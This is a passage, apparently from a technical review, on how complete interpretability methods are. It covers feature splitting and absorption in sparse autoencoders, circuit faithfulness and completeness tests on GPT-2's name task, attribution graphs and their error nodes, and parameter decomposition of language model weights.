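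### When a thousand latents beat two

The loss can also favour divisions that correspond to nothing in the data. When Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on their name sentences, the SAEs used ten or more latents instead of two to represent the order of the two names. Each was active on a small, mostly separate group of sentences. Similar latents appeared with other random seeds and other training sentences, so chance in training doesn't fully explain them.

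They reproduced the effect with two clouds of artificial points in 100 dimensions. The clouds are centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 2, and every point has random noise with a variance of 1 in each dimension. More than 95% of the points can be assigned to the right cloud, so a sensible dictionary would have two latents.

The researchers compared the best two-latent dictionary of that kind with a dictionary of 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from the data. The larger dictionary had a lower total loss at every penalty weight they tried, up to the point where the two-latent dictionary was inactive on almost every input. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so collecting more data wouldn't change the result.

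The noise probably explains this. The average squared length of a point is 104, and 100 of that is noise. The two ideal latents lie along a single line, so they can account for at most 5 of the 104 and leave at least 95% unexplained. Among 1,000 random directions, some will happen to resemble the noise in any given point. A researcher who trusted the loss would conclude that the data had hundreds of parts.

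### Whether latents divide into smaller ones

If wide dictionaries build latents by combining simpler features, it should be possible to split those latents into the simpler features. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another dictionary's directions instead of on activations. They rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from a set of 2,304 "meta-latents", using an average of four per direction.

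The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. To check whether these breakdowns made sense, the researchers had a language model pick which of five latents matched a set of meta-latent descriptions. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

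Stitching showed that small dictionaries are incomplete. If large dictionaries contain latents that aren't atomic, no single width gives a canonical set of latents, as Leask and colleagues conclude.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't show that the network handles Einstein as a combination of other features. An indivisible "Einstein" feature could have a direction that overlaps with that of a "scientist" feature because the network uses the two in similar ways.

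### The case for a single set

Peng and colleagues agree that many latents are composite, but they expect the composites to break up in larger dictionaries. They call a latent that mixes several atomic features a molecule. Suppose that a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and that every pet in the data is one or the other:

- With one latent to spare for this family, the best choice points mostly towards "pet" and is active on all pets.
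- With two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent is active on all pets.
- With three, the dictionary can have a latent for each atom, and the general one returns.

They found this pattern in dictionaries for one of their embedding models. The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning that activated the latent for "starts with a":

| Width | Active latents allowed | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
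|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general latent in most cases. At 131,072, the general latent was again active in nearly all cases, alongside the specific ones. Across three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and species), the dictionaries recovered both general and specific features best at the two largest widths.

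The table doesn't show that width brought the general latent back, because the largest dictionary could also use four times as many latents at once. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents at once as the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared at middle widths. They suggest that a tight limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting.

This offers another way to read the meta-SAE results. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used, the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44 while the width grew 128-fold. If that was too few for GPT-2's activations, the dictionaries would have had to combine features at any width. Nobody knows the right number, though. In the first-letter tests on Gemma, dictionaries with many active latents missed fewer cases but responded to more words that started with other letters.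 Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing width or sparsity alone wouldn't solve absorption.

Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models. Repeating their test on single-token activations with a larger allowance would do more to settle the dispute than further examples from either side.

When one feature includes another, even the atomic theory specifies only which inputs should activate each latent and leaves the narrower feature's direction partly open. If every "dog" input is also a "pet" input, a dictionary can subtract some of the "pet" direction from its "dog" latent and make the "pet" latent stronger on dogs to compensate. This changes neither the reconstruction nor which inputs activate each latent. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that their uniqueness result is so strong that it might lead readers to doubt its starting assumption that activations are sparse sums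 of fixed features.

### Features that trace a curve

Some quantities have no natural units to split into. A network might represent the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. are close together. An SAE can cover the circle with latents pointing in evenly spaced directions, each active for one stretch of the day. If only one latent can be active at a time, the reconstruction keeps improving as latents are added:

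| Latents around the circle | Average share of squared length unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 36 | 0.25% |

Tripling the number of latents cuts the error to about a ninth, and no number is the right place to stop. But if two latents can be active at once, four of them, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild every point exactly. The same circle could therefore count as one curved feature, two dimensions, four latents or 36. The sparsity setting affects the count here, as the gene threshold did for the strip of brain tissue.

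Peng and colleagues argue that curves are compatible with atomic features. If the strengths of a few atomic features rise and fall together, the activations trace a curve even when the features' directions are unrelated. They found small sets of latents that reproduced the curved arrangements of dates and colours. This shows that a list of directions can describe a curve, but the network might still use the curve as a single part.

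### Longer lists with less reliable entries

A wider dictionary usually gives a better reconstruction and has latents that are easier to describe, but Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a drawback. They collected 15 passages that activated a latent, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. A latent for watermelons, for instance, should respond to new sentences about watermelons.

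Many latents did well, but some with very clear descriptions did not. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in a Gemma 2 dictionary of a million latents, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these failures, because in a blind test people judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

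Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, both in seven SAE designs and in the large Gemma dictionaries. Absorption is one likely cause, since a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can activate in place of general ones on some inputs. But Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that needed a long context, which removed 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. The trend therefore describes the more common and simpler latents, and nobody has measured how reliable the others are.

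### Dictionaries with several levels

Cell atlases avoid choosing one grain by listing classes, subclasses and clusters together. Some SAE designs do something similar. Matryoshka dictionaries, named after the nested Russian dolls, have several nested groups of latents, each of which has to rebuild the activation by itself. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the training loss adds up the errors for several sizes:

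$$L = \sum_{m} \|x-\hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Jin and colleagues tested a version with group sizes of 2,048, 8,192, 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536. Suppose that the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" is not. If the general latent did not activate on "short", the smallest group would rebuild that word badly, so absorption would raise the loss. In their tests on Gemma 2, Matryoshka dictionaries had the least splitting and absorption of all the designs. They also damaged the model's predictions the most, because latents that have to work well in a small group are not the best ones for the whole dictionary.

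Jin and colleagues propose a penalty that avoids this drawback. The penalty is larger the more closely a latent's direction matches that of its nearest neighbour, and larger still if both are strongly active. An absorbing latent points partly in the direction of the general one, so the penalty discourages absorption. It reduced splitting and absorption, though by less than the Matryoshka design did, and didn't harm the reconstruction. Jin and colleagues note that it could also push apart two real features that happen to point in similar directions.

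*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can be active only when that parent is. A general latent is therefore active, though possibly very weakly, whenever one of its specific latents is. During training, the method periodically moves latents that have stopped activating to parents with more left to explain.

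The hardest part is deciding what counts as a parent. Earlier work treated a general latent as the parent of a specific one if the specific latent was active only when the general one was. Cao and colleagues show that this test can pair unrelated latents. One latent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also faintly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so the test counted a latent for political parties as its child. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, so it passed as the parent of almost any other latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to point towards the specific concept, as measured by a probe.

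By this stricter standard, their design found far more genuine pairs than other SAEs, and it did about as well as the Matryoshka design on most of the common tests. The comparison somewhat favours their design, which meets half of the standard by construction. A tree also allows each latent only one parent, but Einstein belongs under both "scientist" and "German".

### Choosing the grain by counting bits

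The sparsity penalty rewards absorption because it counts activity. Another possibility is to count information. The minimum description length principle prefers the list that allows the shortest complete message, which has to include both the list itself and a description of every activation to an agreed accuracy. (Peng and colleagues use "description length" for something else, the number of active latents.)

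The two-feature example shows the difference. On 20% of inputs only the general feature is present, on 5% both are, and on 75% neither is. An event of probability *P* takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*) bits to report with the best code, so the averages are:

| Latents and code | Active latents per input | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal latents, each reported separately | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Absorbed latents, each reported separately | 0.25 | 1.01 |
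| Ideal latents, with the specific one reported only if the general one is active | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Absorption still saves bits if each latent is encoded separately. A code that follows the hierarchy removes this advantage because it uses no bits for "short" when the word doesn't start with S. Its length is 0.99 bits, the minimum for these three cases.

We can also use the principle to decide when to split a latent. In GPT-2 small an activation has 768 entries, so at 16 bits per entry a new direction adds 12,288 bits to the list. Splitting a latent that is active 100,000 times in the data is worthwhile if it saves more than about 0.12 bits each time. If the latent is active only 1,000 times, the split has to save more than about 12 bits each time.

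How finely the parts are split depends on the amount of data, the accuracy and the code, so two teams could still produce different lists, though they could at least explain exactly why. For safety, the more serious drawback is that a rare feature may never save enough bits to justify an entry, however dangerous its effects. A feature that appears ten times would have to save over 1,200 bits each time.

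### Fitting the grain to the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several widths and using whichever suits the task. They admit that their methods don't identify that width, but the task often provides some guidance. Someone building a monitor for harmful requests needs latents that together respond to all of them, and may not care whether there is one latent or fifty. Someone investigating why a model confuses two chemical elements needs a separate latent for each.

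Even heavy splitting need not undermine a claim that a feature is absent. If a researcher wants to show that no feature for deception takes part in some circuit, it doesn't matter whether the dictionary has one deception latent or a hundred, as long as the search covers them all. Absorption is harder to guard against. A description such as "the word 'short'" gives no sign that the latent also carries the information that the word starts with S. If an apparently unrelated latent had absorbed part of a deception feature, a researcher who searched the list by its descriptions would miss it. To find it, they would have to compare every latent's direction with a probe for deception, or test each latent's effect on the model's behaviour.

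## Checking that a circuit leaves out nothing that matters

A circuit has to cover only one behaviour, so its completeness should be easier to check than a dictionary's. Researchers can switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the network behaves the same way. But a circuit can pass that test and still omit parts the network uses.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang, Variengien and colleagues defined the standard tests in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They were studying a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Makelov and colleagues later used the same task.

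They searched the network's 144 attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and found a circuit of 26. They measured performance by how much higher the network scored the right name than the wrong one, using logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 for the whole network. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that mention three different names, so that it no longer carried information about which name appeared twice.

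Let *F*(*M*) be the average difference for the whole network *M* and *F*(*C*) the average for the circuit *C* alone, and let *C*∖*K* mean the circuit without the heads in *K*. The circuit is:

- *faithful* if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small;
- *complete* if |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for every subset *K* of the circuit, so that the circuit and the network respond alike to any removal;
- *minimal* if, for every head in the circuit, there is some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter.

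Two heads that back each other up show why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose heads A and B can each pass the right name to the output. The difference between the two names' scores is 4 if at least one head is working and 0 if neither is.

| Heads removed | Circuit with only A | Circuit with A and B | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | – | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | – | 0 | 0 |

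The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing A destroys the circuit's performance but doesn't change the network's. The circuit with both heads matches the network in every row. It is also minimal, because removing A makes a difference once B is gone, even though removing A alone does not.

Common search methods miss such pairs. If researchers test each head in an otherwise intact network, neither A nor B seems to matter, so the circuit omits both. If they permanently delete heads as they go, they delete whichever of the two they test first and then have to keep the other, so the circuit depends on the order of the search.

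*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and describes an experiment that reveals it. The researchers run the network on an altered sentence that lacks the necessary information, then restore the original output of one head at a time. Restoring either A or B brings the answer back, so the experiment detects both. It has the opposite weakness, though. It misses pairs of heads that work only together, because restoring just one of them doesn't bring the answer back. The researchers therefore recommend running both kinds of experiment and combining the results.

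Wang and colleagues found backups of this kind in GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, but removing all three lowered the difference between the two names' scores by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to their circuit.

### Testing a few subsets out of millions

A circuit of 26 heads has 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million, subsets, and testing each one means running the model on many sentences. Automatic methods often produce circuits with hundreds of connections, and a circuit of 402 connections has about 10<sup>121</sup> subsets. Nobody can test them all, so researchers look for subsets that are likely to show that the circuit is missing something.

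Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing ten random subsets of heads, each functional group of heads (such as all the name movers), and the subsets found by ten greedy searches. Each search built up a subset one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and network as large as possible. The random subsets and functional groups produced only small gaps, but the greedy searches found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the network's whole score of 3.56. The subsets from the greedy searches usually mixed heads from several groups, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

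A simpler circuit without the backup heads was more faithful than the full circuit: its score was within 0.1 of the network's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. But random and group removals quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Adding the backup heads fixed these easily found omissions, though greedy searches still found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

A circuit is incomplete if even one gap is large, so finding a few small gaps doesn't prove that it is complete. A greedy search is a tougher test than random sampling, but it can also miss the subset with the largest gap.

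These tests also cover only the kind of component that the researchers chose to list. Wang and colleagues listed attention heads and left the network's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, running throughout. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the network unable to do the task, so even a complete list of attention heads would not fully explain the behaviour.

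### Other measures called completeness

Later papers often replace the subset test with a simpler one, removing the whole circuit and measuring the damage. Chen, Yang and colleagues use this version and count a large change in the network's output as a good result. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, report how much of the original answer's probability is left, so the best possible score is 0. One of their circuits, with 11 neurons, has a "completeness" of 0.2, which means removing it eliminated most of the probability.

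The simpler test catches missing backups but not missing partners. In the example with two heads, removing a circuit that contains only A leaves B working, so the network does the task as well as before and the circuit fails the test. If A and B instead worked only together, removing A would destroy the behaviour, so a circuit containing only A would pass despite omitting B. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best score on this test needs only one member of each group of parts that work only together. Testing faithfulness catches that omission, because A alone can't do the task, so researchers need both results.

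### Whether a circuit makes the network's mistakes

A circuit that explains how a network does a task should also explain why the network sometimes fails. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each circuit's answer with the network's answer instead of the correct one. In 100,000 sentences about two people, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the correct one 884 times.

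The researchers tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand and circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The table shows how often each circuit gave the network's answer when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values:

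| Circuit | Network right | Network right by a margin similar to its errors | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the correct answer instead. The circuit found by hand was right on about 85% of the sentences that the network got wrong. Errors are so rare that this barely affects the average score, and the same circuit agreed with the network on about 98.8% of all the sentences. The EAP-IG circuit did best on errors, but it had about 6,500 connections, compared with about 260 for Edge Pruning. As with dictionaries, the scores also depend on the kind of ablation. When the researchers used activations from another sentence instead of averages, the circuit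 found by hand reproduced 40.6% of the errors but only 91.2% of the correct answers.

The gap could arise because the network's errors are mostly close calls, which a small inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse. To test this, Zhang, Geng and colleagues paired errors with correct answers for which the network had about equally strong preferences, and found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. The table's middle column gives the agreement on those correct answers. The gap for EAP-IG shrank from 57 to 40 points, so close calls explain part of it, but a large gap remained for every circuit.

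Narrow margins explain more of the gap between correct answers and errors on multiple-choice science questions. One circuit for the model Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. But it reproduced only 46.7% of the correct answers whose margins were similar to those of the errors, so no sign remained that errors were harder to reproduce. For Gemma 2 2B on an easier set of questions, however, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes after accounting for margins.

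Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search helped only partly. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

#### What the circuit found by hand was missing

Zhang, Geng and colleagues then looked for heads to add back to the circuit found by hand, favouring those that reproduced more errors without losing many correct answers. They added 63 entries to the original 26, where each entry is a head at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

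Two controls suggest that the added heads take part in the errors. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. For example, the network wrongly answers "Courtney" after "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The researchers replaced what the added heads had read from the object's position with what they would have read if the object were "snack". This restored the correct answer for 107 of the 137 errors that the additions had reproduced. The object shouldn't affect who receives it, so a search for the parts that make the answers correct can leave these heads out.

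The extended circuit has more than three times as many entries as the original. Most of the added entries contribute little to getting the right answer, but someone investigating the network's failures would need them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues treat error agreement as necessary but not sufficient, because a circuit might give the same wrong answer as the network for a different reason. They studied only one such extension in detail.

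Small circuits may find it especially easy to pass tests that cover only the most likely answers. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, is enough to reproduce the top of its output distribution.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

An attention head can do several unrelated jobs, so some researchers build circuits out of latents instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for doing this that also marks some of the places where a circuit is incomplete.

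It uses a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. A per-layer transcoder does this for a single layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors as fixed corrections called error nodes. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt, because the errors are different for every input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

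An attribution graph for the prompt shows how much each token, active latent and error node contributes to later latents and to the output. Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing back from the output always ends either at the prompt's tokens or at an error node, where the explanation stops.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph the latents explain:

- The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens.
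- The *completeness score* takes one step at a time. It measures the share of each node's direct inputs that come from tokens or latents instead of error nodes, and gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

Suppose the graph is a single chain in which every node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80 for a chain of any length. The replacement score is 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 0.64, for a chain of two steps and 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 0.41, for four steps.

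On one prompt, the graph from per-layer transcoders had a replacement score of 0.37 and a completeness score of 0.78. With a cross-layer transcoder, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. Path length may explain why the replacement score rose so much more than the completeness score. On another prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. If each step kept a share equal to the completeness score, paths of those lengths would give replacement scores of 0.78<sup>3.7</sup>, or about 0.40, and 0.80<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 0.60. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having fewer steps, not from smaller errors at each step.

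A shorter path may also leave out real steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph merges into latents in the first layer. The per-layer graph also shows latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph hides. If the network works as the per-layer graph shows, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge it might, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

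*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. Their advantage over per-layer transcoders may not extend to every kind of network. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), the two types performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs of an image model.

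#### What the scores don't count

A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it, and the pruned nodes then count as errors in the scores. One graph had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default pruning level), and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams in published case studies show even less. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as latents that activate when a prompt is about arithmetic.

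Other omissions don't lower the scores. The method takes as given which tokens each attention head attends to and explains only the information the head passes on. When a model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a latent for text following "(b)". It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step affected the answer by directing attention, and no error node marked the omission.

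The graph also normally leaves out inactive latents. Ameisen and colleagues found latents for "can't answer" that other latents switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain why a model makes up an answer, a researcher has to know why those latents were inactive.

Error nodes do give a warning when the transcoder itself fails. In a graph for a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers couldn't trace what had led to the model's refusal, but it was obvious from the graph that something was missing.

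Error nodes guarantee the right output, so a better test is to change the same thing in both the corrected model and the original and see whether they still respond alike, as in the subset test for circuits. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer. Even a graph with few error nodes may therefore poorly predict what would happen if some of its parts were absent.

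The website Neuronpedia scores smaller graphs in which people have grouped related latents. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's completeness score counts an input as explained only if it comes from a grouped latent. Two graphs with the same "completeness" can therefore meet different standards.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

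In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits that pass the same tests. They found one circuit for the task with two names, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time when everything outside it was set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of those sizes would share out of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500.

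Twenty searches without the penalty found circuits with an average of 987 connections, but only 20 connections appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, only 11 did. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks also had little in common.

Both circuits also passed the removal test. Removing the smaller one reduced the network's accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would give, yet it left 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections in place. So either the 96 shared connections are vital, or the other circuit can't perform the task while the rest of the network is active. A collapse in accuracy after a circuit is removed therefore doesn't show that it is the only circuit that can perform the task.

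Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a network has many mechanisms for one task, all active in normal use. They also prove that many circuits with little overlap can exist if a circuit's effect is roughly the sum of its connections' contributions, because a large network has an enormous number of combinations of connections with nearly the same total.

The tests may also be too easy. The smallest circuit they found has three connections, from the input to the first MLP, then to one late attention head, then to the output. With everything else set to zero, it produced the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that, in the intact network, this head lowers the score of the name it attends to. Without other input to direct it, the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence, and so lowers the repeated name's score twice and the other name's score once.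 That would usually favour the right answer, but the intact network uses other heads to steer attention away from the repeated name. Some of the alternative circuits may likewise work only when the rest of the network is removed.

A stricter target makes the circuits found in different runs more alike. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times and required only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined connections. When they required each circuit to match the network's whole output distribution, the least similar pair shared 34%. But in tests by Zhang, Geng and colleagues, circuits that had to match the whole distribution still missed most of the network's errors, so a stricter target reduces the number of candidates without making them complete.

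Even a circuit with no missing parts might not show how the network does the task, because more than one explanation may fit it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that, in simple networks and tasks, one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

### Circuits that change with the examples

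Details of the search that have nothing to do with the task can also change the circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had an average of 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in all of them. Another method gave different circuits when they changed the names in the sentences, although the task was the same.

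*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) describes similar results for other tasks. Adding, removing or swapping a few examples, or paraphrasing the prompts, can change a circuit substantially. The paper's remedy is to run the search many times, each time deleting a random share of the examples. The final circuit includes a component if more than a share τ of the runs included it and excludes it if more than τ left it out. Otherwise, the method abstains on that component.

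If each example has a probability *p* of deletion, then with high statistical confidence no change to *r* or fewer examples could reverse a decision to include or exclude a component, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

For instance, deleting 90% of the examples each time and requiring 95% agreement protects the decisions against any five changes. On language tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. In an image classifier, a circuit for crocodiles kept neurons for features such as teeth and dropped a neuron for birds.

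A stable circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose two heads back each other up and each run of the search keeps one of them at random. Each head appears in about half the runs, so the method abstains on both, and the final circuit contains neither. Researchers looking for omissions should examine the components on which the method abstained, since backups may be among them.

The guarantee also covers only small changes to the examples. Wang and colleagues wrote passages that mention both names twice, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives her some milk. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. They had expected such passages to cause trouble because of what they knew about the circuit, but some heads in it behaved in ways their account didn't cover. Even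 if the circuit had passed every subset test on the original sentences, it might have needed more parts for these passages.

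## Dividing up the weights so that the parts add up to the whole

A network's weights stay the same whatever the input, whereas a circuit can change when researchers change the examples. Parameter decomposition divides the weights into parts that add up to the original weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to do this for a whole language model, apart from the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations.

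### Pieces and a leftover

A layer's weights form matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. The method writes each matrix *W* as a sum:

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors *u<sub>c</sub>* and *v<sub>c</sub>*. It measures how far the incoming activation points along *v<sub>c</sub>* and adds that amount of *u<sub>c</sub>* to the output. There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, because the weight matrix may handle many features in superposition. Δ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of the pieces, so the equation is exact by definition.

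Suppose *W* doubles both entries of an activation. Here are two ways to divide it into pieces with nothing left over:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{A}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{B}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{P}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}$$

For the input (1, 0), A gives the right output, (2, 0), and B contributes nothing. P and Q give (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the network would need both to produce (2, 0). It would also need both for the input (0, 1). If the two entries stand for unrelated features, A and B are the better description of what the matrix does, but both pairs add up to the whole matrix.

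An exact sum is therefore a weak kind of completeness. An empty list passes, because the leftover is then the whole matrix, and so does a list of every individual weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for short descriptions of when individual weights matter. Even in sparse transformers, they found descriptions that held up on new text for only 12 to 31% of the weights.

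Because the pieces and the leftover add up to these matrices, together they must contain any mechanism in the matrices, even one that no text has ever activated. A dictionary of features can't guarantee this.

### Removing what an input does not need

Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces towards four aims:

- *Faithful to the parameters*: the pieces add up to the original weights, with a small leftover.
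- *Minimal*: each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- *Mechanistically faithful*: the output survives the removal of any combination of the pieces that the input doesn't need.
- *Simple*: each piece involves as little machinery as possible.

It would be much easier to remove all the unneeded pieces at once and check the output, but a bad list can pass that test. Suppose the matrix that doubles its input receives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Someone lists A, B and P, which makes the leftover −P, and claims that (1, 1) needs only P:

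| Input | Right output | Piece supposedly needed | Output from that piece alone | Output after removing only the leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | A | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | B | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | P | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |

P is spurious, as removing the leftover shows, but this list still looks better than A and B alone because it adds up exactly and needs only one piece per input, whereas (1, 1) needs both A and B. In the extreme, a list could contain one made-up piece for each text in the training data. It would then be a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the network works.

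To judge what an input needs, a second network predicts an importance *g<sub>c</sub>* between 0 and 1 for every piece at every position in the text. During training, the researchers multiply each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where *r<sub>c</sub>* can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The leftover always has an importance of 0. The training loss penalizes high importance and also penalizes any change in the model's output.

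Two unrelated pieces that write in the same direction add up to another piece of rank one, so a further penalty encourages simplicity. The penalty on a piece rises slightly faster than the number of positions where that piece is important. The penalty is about 11% higher for one piece that is important at 1,000 positions than for two pieces that are important at 500 each, so training favors separating them.

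#### From random to adversarial removal

The method grew out of two earlier ones. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used components that were each as large as the whole network, estimated their importance from gradients, and kept only the most important. This was too computationally demanding for anything but toy models, and worked only if the researchers guessed roughly how many components an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced the rank-one pieces and the learned importance, and chose the values of *r<sub>c</sub>* at random.

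They tested their method on toy networks, including the one that stores five features in two dimensions. They allowed 20 pieces for that network's first matrix, but only five were more than negligibly large, and each of those matched one feature. When they inserted a two-by-two matrix that passes its input on unchanged, the method used two pieces for it.

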